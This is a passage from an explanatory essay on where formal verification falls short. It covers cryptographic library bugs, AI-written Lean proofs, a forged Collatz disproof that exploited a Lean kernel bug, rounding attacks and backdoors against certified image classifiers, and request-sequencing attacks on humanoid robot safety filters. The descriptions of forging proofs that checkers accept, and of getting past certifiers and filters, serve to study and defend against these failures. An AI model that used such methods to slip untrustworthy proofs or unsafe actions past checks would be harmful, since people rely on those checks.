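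More bugs have turned up since. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27355 · Crates.Io · Libcrux-Poly1305* (2026) describes a message-authentication function in libcrux that crashed on every call because of a wrong constant. Symbolic Software found that a Cryspen add-on for encrypted web connections rejected about 75% of valid signatures of one common type, because it accepted a signature only if two numbers both had a leading zero bit, which happens a quarter of the time. One ordinary test would have exposed the first bug, and a handful would have exposed the second. These cases support Bhargavan's point about testing, but they also suggest that Cryspen did too little of it.

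A bug in GitLab's list of advisories for *libcrux-ml-dsa* could matter more to the argument. The AVX2 code for checking ML-DSA signatures mishandled a case it should have rejected. Cryspen had marked the AVX2 arithmetic module for full verification, but it's unclear from the advisory whether a checked proof covered the faulty function. If one did, this is a bug in verified code, which Bhargavan said nobody had found.

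### What a clear statement of the boundary would have changed

An accurate public list of proved modules would have shown Signal's developers that the backend on most of their users' phones had no checked proofs, and that the interface they relied on needed its own tests across backends. The list would not have removed any of the nine bugs in unverified code. Cryspen did warn that libcrux was a pre-release and asked users to get in touch before relying on it, but that warning applied equally to every module, so testers could not use it to decide which modules to test first.

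The benefit would have been more direct for the ML-KEM specification and proof errors. Red Sky Alliance describes Kobeissi's proposal that projects publish a machine-readable list of which modules, properties and platforms have completed proofs. If Cryspen had generated its status table from the build, the table could not have shown "yes" for an admitted module. Running the slow proofs would probably also have exposed the false lemma. Neither measure would have caught the faulty multiplication, because F\* accepts axioms without proof. Finding that error takes a person who reads the definition or a test that compares it with the processor's behavior.

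Kobeissi's comparison with Amazon's verified cryptographic library suggests that this is achievable. That library has the same types of gap, but Amazon documents what its proofs cover and checks them automatically whenever the code changes.

The cost of producing proofs is also falling. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, an AI system that wrote the internal specifications and proofs for production code in 11.4 hours for about $467. People still supplied the top-level contracts and a trusted library of definitions, where an error such as a wrong rounding constant could go undetected. The paper states that the proofs cover the portable backend, not the backends that use special processor instructions, so anyone whose machine selects one of those faster backends can tell that the proofs don't cover the code it runs.

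## A verified compression program and a forged proof in Lean

Many of the proofs that AI systems now write are in Lean, a programming language and a tool for writing proofs that a computer can check. A programmer can write a function in Lean, then state and prove a theorem about it in the same file. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. If the kernel works correctly, it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a person, an AI or an automatic search. This is why Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, write that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" in their project.

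Anyone who uses a program verified in Lean still has to trust Lean's kernel and the software that runs the program. Both turned out to have serious bugs in 2026.

### What the lean-zip theorem covers

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input," wrote Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, in *Lean* (2026), a set of slides from March. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April, reproduces one of the main theorems. For any data shorter than one gigabyte, and any compression level,

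decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

By itself, this theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, not damaged or malicious downloads. It also doesn't require the data to get smaller, so a program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. Lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format and the checksum, so these limits are no reason to suspect the program, but "every possible input" is stronger than the theorem supports.

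### Fuzzing lean-zip

The blogger had Claude, Anthropic's AI, test lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to try to make it crash or misbehave. The blogger first deleted all the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early.

Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the program, including the code for unpacking ZIP archives and decompressing gzip files. It also wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib, and used tools that detect memory errors as a program runs. After 105,823,818 executions, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it had found two other bugs.

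One bug was in the parser that reads ZIP archives. An archive lists the size of each compressed file inside it, and the parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the archive's own size. A 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the size first. The blog post describes the tested code as "purely the verified code", but no one had written a specification for this parser or proved a theorem about it.

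The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, because each array needs 24 bytes of bookkeeping. A 64-bit number goes back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so for the largest possible n the sum was

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23.

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and copied in the file's contents, which ran past the end of that space. Attackers can sometimes use a buffer overflow like this to take control of a program. When the post appeared, every version of Lean 4 had the bug, and a fix was awaiting approval.

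The same unchecked number in the archive could trigger both bugs. A size check in the parser would have protected people from both when they unpacked ZIP files with lean-zip, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the overflow.

### Whether the bugs count against the proof

Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which is about functions that turn one array of bytes into another. One can object that the post's title is unfair, because the proof did not cover the code that contained the bugs.

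But people run the whole program. When someone opens the malicious archive, lean-zip fails while reading the file, before the verified decompressor has any data to process, so the decompressor's correctness doesn't help that user. The objection is also weaker for the runtime than for the parser. Lean-zip's developers could have specified the parser and proved it correct. But proofs about Lean programs assume the runtime is correct, so more theorems about lean-zip would have left the runtime's overflow in place.

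The 105 million executions without a memory error barely tested the theorem, which is about right answers. Fuzzing detects crashes, hangs and memory errors, and Klaus and colleagues point out that it can miss a wrong answer that causes none of these. The executions are better evidence of memory safety, especially since the same search did catch a memory error in the runtime. But Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, verified or not, and Claude, in its own assessment, credited the language's type system. To find out what the proofs added, someone would have to fuzz an unverified compression program written in Lean.

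An older study of the CompCert compiler is a better test of a proof. Yang and colleagues (2011) used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs and compared how different compilers handled them. This can expose crashes as well as wrong results, the kind of error CompCert's proof rules out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts that they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

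Besides bugs in unverified code, Fonseca and colleagues found two in the verification tools themselves. The fuzzing of lean-zip could not have found a bug in the verification tools, because the blogger had removed the proofs, leaving nothing for the kernel to check.

### A forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false, although extensive testing had found no exception. The proof had no gaps and used no extra axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently in Rust.

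The proof was a forgery. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kumar had found a bug in the kernel and used it to publicise a new company, which relies on a different proof checker. Anyone who read the proof, including Claude, could see that it was forged.

De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains the bug. Lean programmers define a type of data by listing the ways to build it. A family tree, for example, could consist of a name and a list of smaller family trees. Here the type "tree" appears inside another type, "list", and the kernel handles this nesting by generating a helper type for "list of trees". Some types also take a parameter that none of their contents mention. The kernel dropped such parameters when it generated the helper type, so it never checked the expressions supplied for them. An attacker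 could supply a meaningless expression, use it to prove a contradiction, and from that prove the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because Lean checks the parameter when it translates a programmer's text for the kernel. The attacker needed a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside Lean and can pass definitions straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also write compiled proof files directly or alter memory, so the kernel has to catch bad definitions by itself.

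On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the forgery to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) gives the same date for the corrected release. Brossard's security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), lists all earlier versions of Lean 4 as affected. It includes a proof of 0 = 1 that the kernel accepted on its strictest setting. Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their proofs.

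### Why the second checker did not help

Nanoda did check the expression that the kernel skipped, but the version that accepted the forgery had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracts a field from a record, a checker has to confirm that the record is of the type the expression names, and Nanoda didn't. The forged proof put an expression with mismatched types in the position that the kernel never inspected. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the kernel's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

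Suppose two checkers each accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated. A proof with an honest mistake will then get past both about once in a million. This estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who can read the source code of both checkers and build one proof that exploits a bug in each. The joint failures in the Knight and Leveson experiment were accidental, whereas here somebody deliberately combined two unrelated bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, also had the kernel's bug, because it reproduces the kernel's handling of these definitions.

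Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that the kernel does too much. The proof assistant Isabelle, which Paulson helped create, builds recursive data types from a few basic axioms outside its kernel, so a mistake in that construction can't produce a contradiction. Lean's history supports this argument. *Lean4Lean* reports that nobody found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history. Soundness bugs came with Lean 4, whose kernel gained several features for speed, including the two that the forgery exploited, nested types and built-in field extraction.

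Paulson also wrote on 30 July that, as far as he knew, no independent checker had ever caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker is evidently worth having, even though a determined attacker got past nanoda.

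### Honest and malicious proofs

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends different checks depending on who might have written the proof. It calls a proof honest if its author wants it to be valid, even if it contains mistakes, and malicious if it was built to mislead the reader or exploit a bug. It classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious.

This is a precaution. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. But AI has made such bugs much easier to find. *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find another soundness bug, which was fixed six days before the one behind the Collatz forgery. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying, "This is going to keep happening."

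Readers can usually check an honest proof by looking for the blue check marks beside the theorem in the editor and printing the list of axioms it depends on, which shows whether it relies on an unfinished proof elsewhere. Neither check is meant to catch a forged proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof that exploits a bug in one of Lean's low-level text functions rather than a flaw in the kernel's logic.

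The manual recommends a tool called comparator for checking a proof that might be malicious. Someone trusted first writes a file containing the theorem's statement without a proof. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment and exports it as plain data, so that the submitter's code cannot interfere with the checking. It checks that the submitted statement and all the definitions it depends on match the trusted file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every chosen kernel accepts the proof.

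The July bug got past even comparator because the faulty definition was part of the exported data. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists another bug that could get past comparator the same way unless the user had added an outside checker such as nanoda.

### Checkers with their own proofs

Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels and a command that runs all of them. Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) explains that the proof assumes set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes like the missing check. Con-leche is also faster than the official kernel.

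This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A kernel bug could matter only if that proof were wrong in a way that exploited the bug, which is unlikely to happen by accident. De Moura is more concerned about Lean's compiler and runtime, which con-leche also depends on. The overflow Claude found through lean-zip was in that runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's runtime is unlikely to also exist in Rust's, so a proof that passes both checkers is fairly safe from such faults.

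### How the Lean community checked the Riemann hypothesis

These checkers soon had an important proof to examine. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It was 17 million lines long, far too much for anyone to read before the community certified it the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

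1. The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file with only the statement in it, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
4. The proof is valid. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the exported proof.

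*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of the individual runs. Nanoda accepted the full proof in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. The older copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one type that the proof used. Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug that Trail of Bits exploited, so a successful build alone would have been weak evidence. To pass every check, a single forged proof would have had to exploit a different bug in almost every checker, including one that has a proof that it contains no such bug.

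This makes the theorem about as certain as any in mathematics, but the same checks would provide less assurance about lean-zip. Unlike a theorem, a verified program has to run, so it also depends on a compiler, a runtime and a processor. Stricter proof checking would not have removed the buffer overflow.

Few proofs get this much attention. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which set out the four checks, noted in mid-November that nobody had applied them systematically to those papers. Size is also becoming an obstacle. De Moura writes that the current method of running external checkers will not work for the largest Lean projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

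## Image classifiers with certified robustness

Proofs about image classifiers concern real numbers, unlike the theorem about lean-zip, which concerns bytes that a computer stores exactly. A computer has to round real numbers, and attackers can exploit the rounding errors.

An image classifier, usually a neural network, scores each possible label for an image and answers with the highest-scoring one. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the classifier's answer changes. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe how defences against such images tend to work against known attacks, then fail against stronger or better-tuned ones.

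Certified robustness is an attempt to escape this cycle. A certificate for an image is a statement that the classifier gives the same answer for that image and every image within distance r of it. The distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing nine grey pixels by 0.1 each gives a distance of √(9 × 0.01) = 0.3.

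As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that confidently calls a cat a dog can get a certificate for "dog". Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and can certify at a chosen radius.

### How to calculate a radius

Suppose a classifier scores an image 2.6 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog", a gap of 1.2. An attacker has to close that gap to change the answer. Let L be a limit on how fast the gap can change, so that between any two images it changes by at most L times their distance. Then for any altered image x′,

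gap(x′) ≥ gap(x) − L · distance(x, x′)

The right-hand side stays positive as long as the distance is less than gap(x)/L, so the predicted label remains "cat" within that distance. This gives the certificate r = gap(x)/L. If L is 4, r is 1.2/4 = 0.3. With more than two labels, the certificate is the smallest r calculated across the rival labels.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows how to compute L, a Lipschitz constant, from a network's weights. Each layer of a simple network multiplies its inputs by weights, and every layer but the last then replaces negative results with zero. The multiplication can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor, and replacing negatives with zero never increases it. Multiplying the factors of all the layers gives L.

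For example, suppose a network takes two pixels as input, with values 1 and 0.6. The first layer doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged, giving 2 and 0.6, so its stretch factor is 2. The "cat" score is the sum of these two outputs, 2.6, and the "dog" score is the first minus the second, 1.4. The gap between the scores is 1.2, twice the second output, which contributes another factor of 2. So L = 2 × 2 = 4 and r = 1.2 / 4 = 0.3.

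In fact the answer can't change until the second pixel falls to zero, a distance of 0.6. The certificate covers only half that distance because it combines the worst case of each layer, and here the two worst cases involve different pixels. In a network with many layers the bound can be far too pessimistic, so developers train networks to keep the bound small.

Certificates underestimate robustness and attacks overestimate it, so the true figure lies between the two results. Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.3. Their attacks failed on 97.46%, so only 1.72% of the images remain undecided. The gap is much wider for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports that at a radius of 0.141 the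 certifier covered about 46% of the test images and attacks succeeded on at least 33%, leaving about 20% undecided.

### Changed answers inside certified regions

If a certificate is valid, every attack inside its region must fail. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found attacks that succeeded. They targeted MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to either prove that no image in a region changes the answer or produce one that does. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to resist attack, and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 0.1 for the digits and 2/255 for the photographs. The attack had three steps:

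1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just certifies it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the certified region that comes closest to changing the answer.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to its pixel values until rounding errors tip the answer over.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each set, with five different routines for calculating the network's output, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The routine with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the successes. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, did not certify any of the darkened digits, but Jia and Rinard got false certifications from it too once they could design the network themselves.

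In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) started with unaltered test images. They changed each image in small steps until the neural network's answer changed, measured how far they had gone, and used a verifier to check whether the network was robust to any change up to exactly that distance. The verifier should never have certified this, because they already had a counterexample. On an ordinary digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons, a verifier of the same type as MIPVerify wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8%). Another verifier, β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a tiny network that only distinguished zeros from ones.

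Jia and Rinard fixed the radius and adjusted the image, while Jin and colleagues fixed the image and, for these verifiers, adjusted the radius. Jin and colleagues' later attack is stronger because it finds false certificates for real test images. But both attacks work at the edge of the certified region. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, where brightness runs from 0 to 255, the certified radius is 333.6087764918925 and the altered image is 333.6087764918924 from the original. Someone able to make that change could just as easily go slightly further and leave the region. The success rates therefore measure how often the verifiers are wrong at the boundary, and are weak evidence of how often an attacker would fool a classifier in use.

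The rates also depend on how one measures the distance. Against simple linear classifiers of digits, Jin and colleagues succeeded on up to 23.24% of images when they calculated the distance with ordinary rounding, but on at most 0.16% when they used a guaranteed upper limit on the true distance. They attacked the neural networks only with the rounded measure, so some of those altered images may lie just outside the region.

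They also attacked randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. A larger majority gives a larger certified radius. The certificate is statistical and has a small stated chance of being wrong. The attack succeeded on up to 21.11% of certified images with 100 copies per image, but on at most 4.79% with 10,000. That drop suggests small samples, rather than rounding, caused many of the failures.

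### How rounding breaks the theorem

The proof that r = gap/L is safe assumes exact arithmetic. Computers usually work in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits, about seven in the common single-precision format. In that format 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1.

Rounding can affect both the scores that the network calculates and the certifier's own calculation of the radius.

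Tobler and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a network of two neurons. It takes one number x and outputs the scores w·x and −w·x, where w is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest positive numbers that single precision can handle. The network picks the first label when x is positive and the second when x is negative. At x = 1 the gap between the scores is 2w, and it changes at a rate of 2w as x changes, so the correct radius is 2w/2w = 1.

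A certifier that Leino and colleagues published in 2021 calculated L as 0 instead of 2w, probably because computing the norm of the weights involves squaring them, and the square of 2w is too small to store in single precision. Dividing the gap by zero gives an unlimited radius, and the certifier approved every answer at every distance.

That certifier also had two ordinary programming errors, one of which did far more damage than rounding at the edge of a region. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a small constant when calculating the stretch factors, which made them too low for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took a digit classifier with no special training for robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but the certifier now reported a certified accuracy of 98.42%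 at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. The other error made the certifier approve any answer for which all the scores were equal, even though the smallest change to the image can then change the answer.

### Repairs and what they cost

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius cannot restore the guarantee, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. They could construct a linear classifier for which the attack still worked after subtracting 0.1. They propose using interval arithmetic instead, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. On randomly generated linear classifiers, this cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero.

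Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that automatically checks a program against its specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and approaches each stretch factor from above, so stopping early can't make the bound too low. For the two-neuron network, its bound is about 10²⁶ times too large, which makes it useless but still safe. On realistic networks, it certifies almost as many inputs as the unverified certifier. On one such network, it certified 95.74% of digits, compared with 95.76% for the unverified certifier.

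The certifier's main drawbacks are the time it takes to calculate the bounds and its restriction to a simple type of network. The calculation took 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, though it is needed only once per network. On CIFAR-10, the simple network's certified accuracy was 36% at a radius of 0.141, while more advanced networks with unverified certifiers had reached 78.1%.

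The Dafny proof still assumes that the network calculates exactly. Murray, one of the certifier's creators, later tested whether the certifier was conservative enough to absorb the network's rounding errors. It was not, but the false certificates found for normally trained networks were at radii of about two millionths or less. A search around the certified test images found no false certificates at the standard radii.

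Murray then changed the digit classifier's weights to add a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and cancel the effect in the next step. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but in single precision, rounding the large numbers loses digits that matter. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found false certificates for 24 of them. The same change on CIFAR-10 produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the certified images.

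Murray's repair adds a term to the check. If E is an upper limit on the combined rounding error at the original image and anywhere in the region, the certifier approves a radius r only if

gap − L · r − E > 0

The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. For digits, the certified share fell only slightly, from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, although measuring the network's actual rounding errors before deployment raised it to 32.95%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method could certify nothing. The new certifier also provides less assurance than the old one in one respect, because a proof assistant has checked the theory but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

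Even a careful rounding analysis must account for how the network will run. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built digit classifiers with a hidden neuron that calculates sums like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and switches on malicious behaviour depending on the result. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another network's behaviour depended on the order of additions, which varies with the hardware and software. With the same software on a graphics card, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

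Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers. All eight missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of those that depended on the order of operations, though no set-up in the experiment triggered the second. The researchers offer no repair, but expect that a sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations. Murray's error limit holds for any order of additions within a layer, but it doesn't cover specialised hardware routines. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network to values coarse enough that rounding errors disappear.

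Based on Murray's evidence, rounding poses little risk to developers who train and run their own networks. The risk is much greater for someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on its certificates.

### Changes that lie outside the radius

Even a flawless certificate covers only small distances. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.141, the certified radius, evenly over all of them, each number changes by about 0.0025, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. Turning a single black pixel white changes the image by √3 ≈ 1.7, twelve times the radius. Adding a white four-by-four-pixel sticker to a black background changes it by √48 ≈ 6.9, or 49 times the radius, while covering under 2% of the picture.

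Rotation has a similar effect because it moves every edge in the image. If turning a handwritten digit slightly switches 20 pixels between black and white, the distance between the two images is √20 ≈ 4.5, about 15 times the radius of 0.3 that Tobler and colleagues used. A person would still read the same digit. If the classifier doesn't, the certificate remains true, because its specification is based on distance and not on what people would recognise as the same object.

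An attacker who goes outside the radius can obtain a new certificate for the wrong answer. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are large in total but hard to notice. The classifier then mislabels the image and issues a certificate with a large radius. That certificate is mathematically valid because it describes the area around the altered image, but it doesn't show that the label is right. Certification uses only the submitted image, so it can't detect whether someone has tampered with it.

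Certificates can also help attackers, who can skip searching inside a certified region. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses certificates to find smaller changes that fool the classifier, reducing their median size by more than 10% compared with similar attacks.

Certified radii have grown, particularly with randomized smoothing. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) gives results for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table's last column converts each radius into an even change across the image, assuming the usual ImageNet size of 224 by 224 pixels.

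| Images | Radius | Certified accuracy | Even change, in brightness steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 44.3% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 12.5% | 9.2 |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 32.7% | 1.0 |

When no certificate is required, the same method correctly labels 85.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 72.3% of ImageNet images. The largest radius in the table covers changing one black pixel to white, but not two.

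Certificates based on Lipschitz constants have no statistical chance of error, but for years they worked only with small networks, most with no more than 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them up to networks with one to two billion. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 rose by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind, and it was still improving as the networks grew. However, changing a single pixel from black to white exceeds that radius.

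## Collision-avoidance filters on humanoid robots

A certificate for an image covers one decision, but a robot makes many decisions a second, and each one limits what it can do next. To stop robots from hitting people and objects, engineers use safety filters, which check a robot's intended motions and change any that would break a safety rule. A filter sits between the task program and the motors, so the same filter can work with a hand-written program or a neural network.

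### How a filter corrects a motion

The filter calculates a safety index, φ, from the robot's state x (its joint positions and speeds, for example) and the positions of nearby obstacles. The robot is in the safe region when φ is zero or less. For collisions, the simplest index is φ = d_min − d, where d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min is the smallest distance allowed.

Suppose the task program proposes a command u_ref. The filter replaces it with the command u that solves this problem:

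minimise ‖u − u_ref‖²

subject to φ̇(x, u) ≤ −λ · φ(x), with u within the motors' limits

Here φ̇ is the rate at which the index would change under the command u, and λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The filter picks the command closest to the proposed one from those that the motors can carry out and that satisfy the inequality, which is called the control barrier function condition. While φ is negative, the index may rise, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero it must not rise, and above zero it must fall.

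Take a hand moving straight towards an obstacle, with motors that can set its speed v instantly. Let d_min be 5 cm and λ be 2 per second. The index is 5 − d, which rises at the speed of the hand, so the condition becomes

v ≤ 2 · (d − 5)

The hand may move at up to 60 cm/s when it is 35 cm away, 20 cm/s at 15 cm, and not at all at 5 cm. If the task program commands a steady 30 cm/s, the filter changes nothing until the hand is 20 cm away, then slows it down. The hand is 5 + 15e^(−2t) cm away t seconds after the slowing begins, so it never gets closer than 5 cm.

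### What the guarantee assumes

Under the theorem behind these filters, a robot stays in the safe region if it starts there and every command satisfies the condition. This guarantee applies only if the optimisation has a solution at every step. If the motors can't deliver any command that satisfies the condition, there is no solution, and the filter has no safe command to send.

The index and its parameters must also fit the task. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *SPARK*, a toolkit and benchmark for humanoid safety, that experts have to redesign the safe controller whenever the robot, task or environment changes. For example, a filter that keeps a wheeled vehicle below a speed limit may not work for a humanoid with the same speed limit, because the humanoid has joint limits and moves differently. When the humanoid stops walking and starts loading boxes, the filter also has to account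 for its arms.

The filter also relies on its measurements and on its model of how the robot moves. For example, *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) proves its filter safe on the assumption that the robot accurately follows commanded velocities.

### Safe requests in an unsafe order

In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) made humanoid robots collide with obstacles using only requests that were individually safe. The attacker is an ordinary user of a robot that serves several people, perhaps in a hospital or a restaurant, and can only make requests, not alter the software or deceive the sensors. The attacker asks the robot for an extra reach before it carries out somebody else's task.

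The robot can safely do either the original task or the extra reach alone. But the reach leaves its arm in a different posture, and when it then starts the original task, it hits an obstacle or gets stuck. Checking the robot's plans against rules might not prevent this, since neither request breaks a rule.

They tested seven filters. One uses the control barrier function condition above. The Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) acts only when the index reaches zero, and makes a positive index fall at a fixed rate. The Sublevel Safe Set algorithm also waits until the index reaches zero, but requires a faster fall the higher the index is. The other four are versions of these that may violate their own condition when they can't meet it, either with a penalty for the violation or by keeping it as small as possible. These always find a command, but the theorem may not cover it.

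In simulations with a single obstacle, Bao and colleagues found a sequence that ended in a collision under every filter. They could choose both the obstacle's position and the extra request, so the experiment shows that such situations exist but not that they are typical. The situations may also have been cramped to begin with. The paper gives the closest approach during the original tasks as between 0.02 and 0.27 cm. If the units are right, the arm was passing within three millimetres of the obstacle before any attack.

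The researchers then picked one simulated attack at random for each filter and repeated it on a real Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. All seven failures happened again. These tests used only the robot's upper body and stationary obstacles, partly because a collision could do $50,000 of damage.

Three of the researchers, including Yifan Sun and Changliu Liu, had helped build SPARK, the toolkit that supplied the filters. Like the testers in DARPA's drone programme, they understood the system well enough to know where to look for failures.

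### Why the filters failed

A real arm has momentum, so its motors can't change its speed instantly. Designers therefore often include the approach speed in the index:

φ = d_min − d + k · v

Suppose k is half a second, d_min is again 5 cm, and a hand is approaching an obstacle at 100 cm/s. The index reaches zero when the hand is 55 cm away. A filter that starts braking there can stop it in time. Now suppose that the filter takes over late, with the hand only 25 cm away and still moving at 100 cm/s. SSA requires the index to fall at a rate of at least η, the escape rate. If the hand brakes at a cm/s², the index changes at a rate of v − k · a, so the filter needs

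a ≥ (v + η) / k

A hand that brakes exactly this hard travels k · (v − η · ln(1 + v/η)) before it stops, where v is its speed at the start. The result depends on η:

| Escape rate η (cm/s) | Braking needed at the start (cm/s²) | Distance travelled before stopping (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 220 | 38 |
| 100 | 400 | 15 |
| 200 | 600 | 9, if the motors could do it |

With the escape rate η at 10, the hand hits the obstacle even though the filter meets its constraint and the index falls at the required rate throughout. With η at 100, the hand stops in time. If the motors can brake at no more than 500 cm/s², the optimisation has no solution at η = 200. In this example, only escape rates between about 40 and 150 work.

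Bao and colleagues found the same pattern in one of their attacks on SSA. The extra reach made the arm approach the obstacle too fast for the escape rate. The filter detected the danger and steered the arm away, but too slowly. Raising the escape rate stopped the attack, but when they raised it further, the attack worked again. The part of the arm nearest the obstacle had switched between the wrist and the elbow, and at some moments the motors could not move the nearest part away as fast as the filter required.

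Only a narrow range of escape rates works, and it varies with the request, task and obstacle. A developer who doesn't know where the obstacles will be can't work out this range in advance, and there may be no setting that stops every attack.

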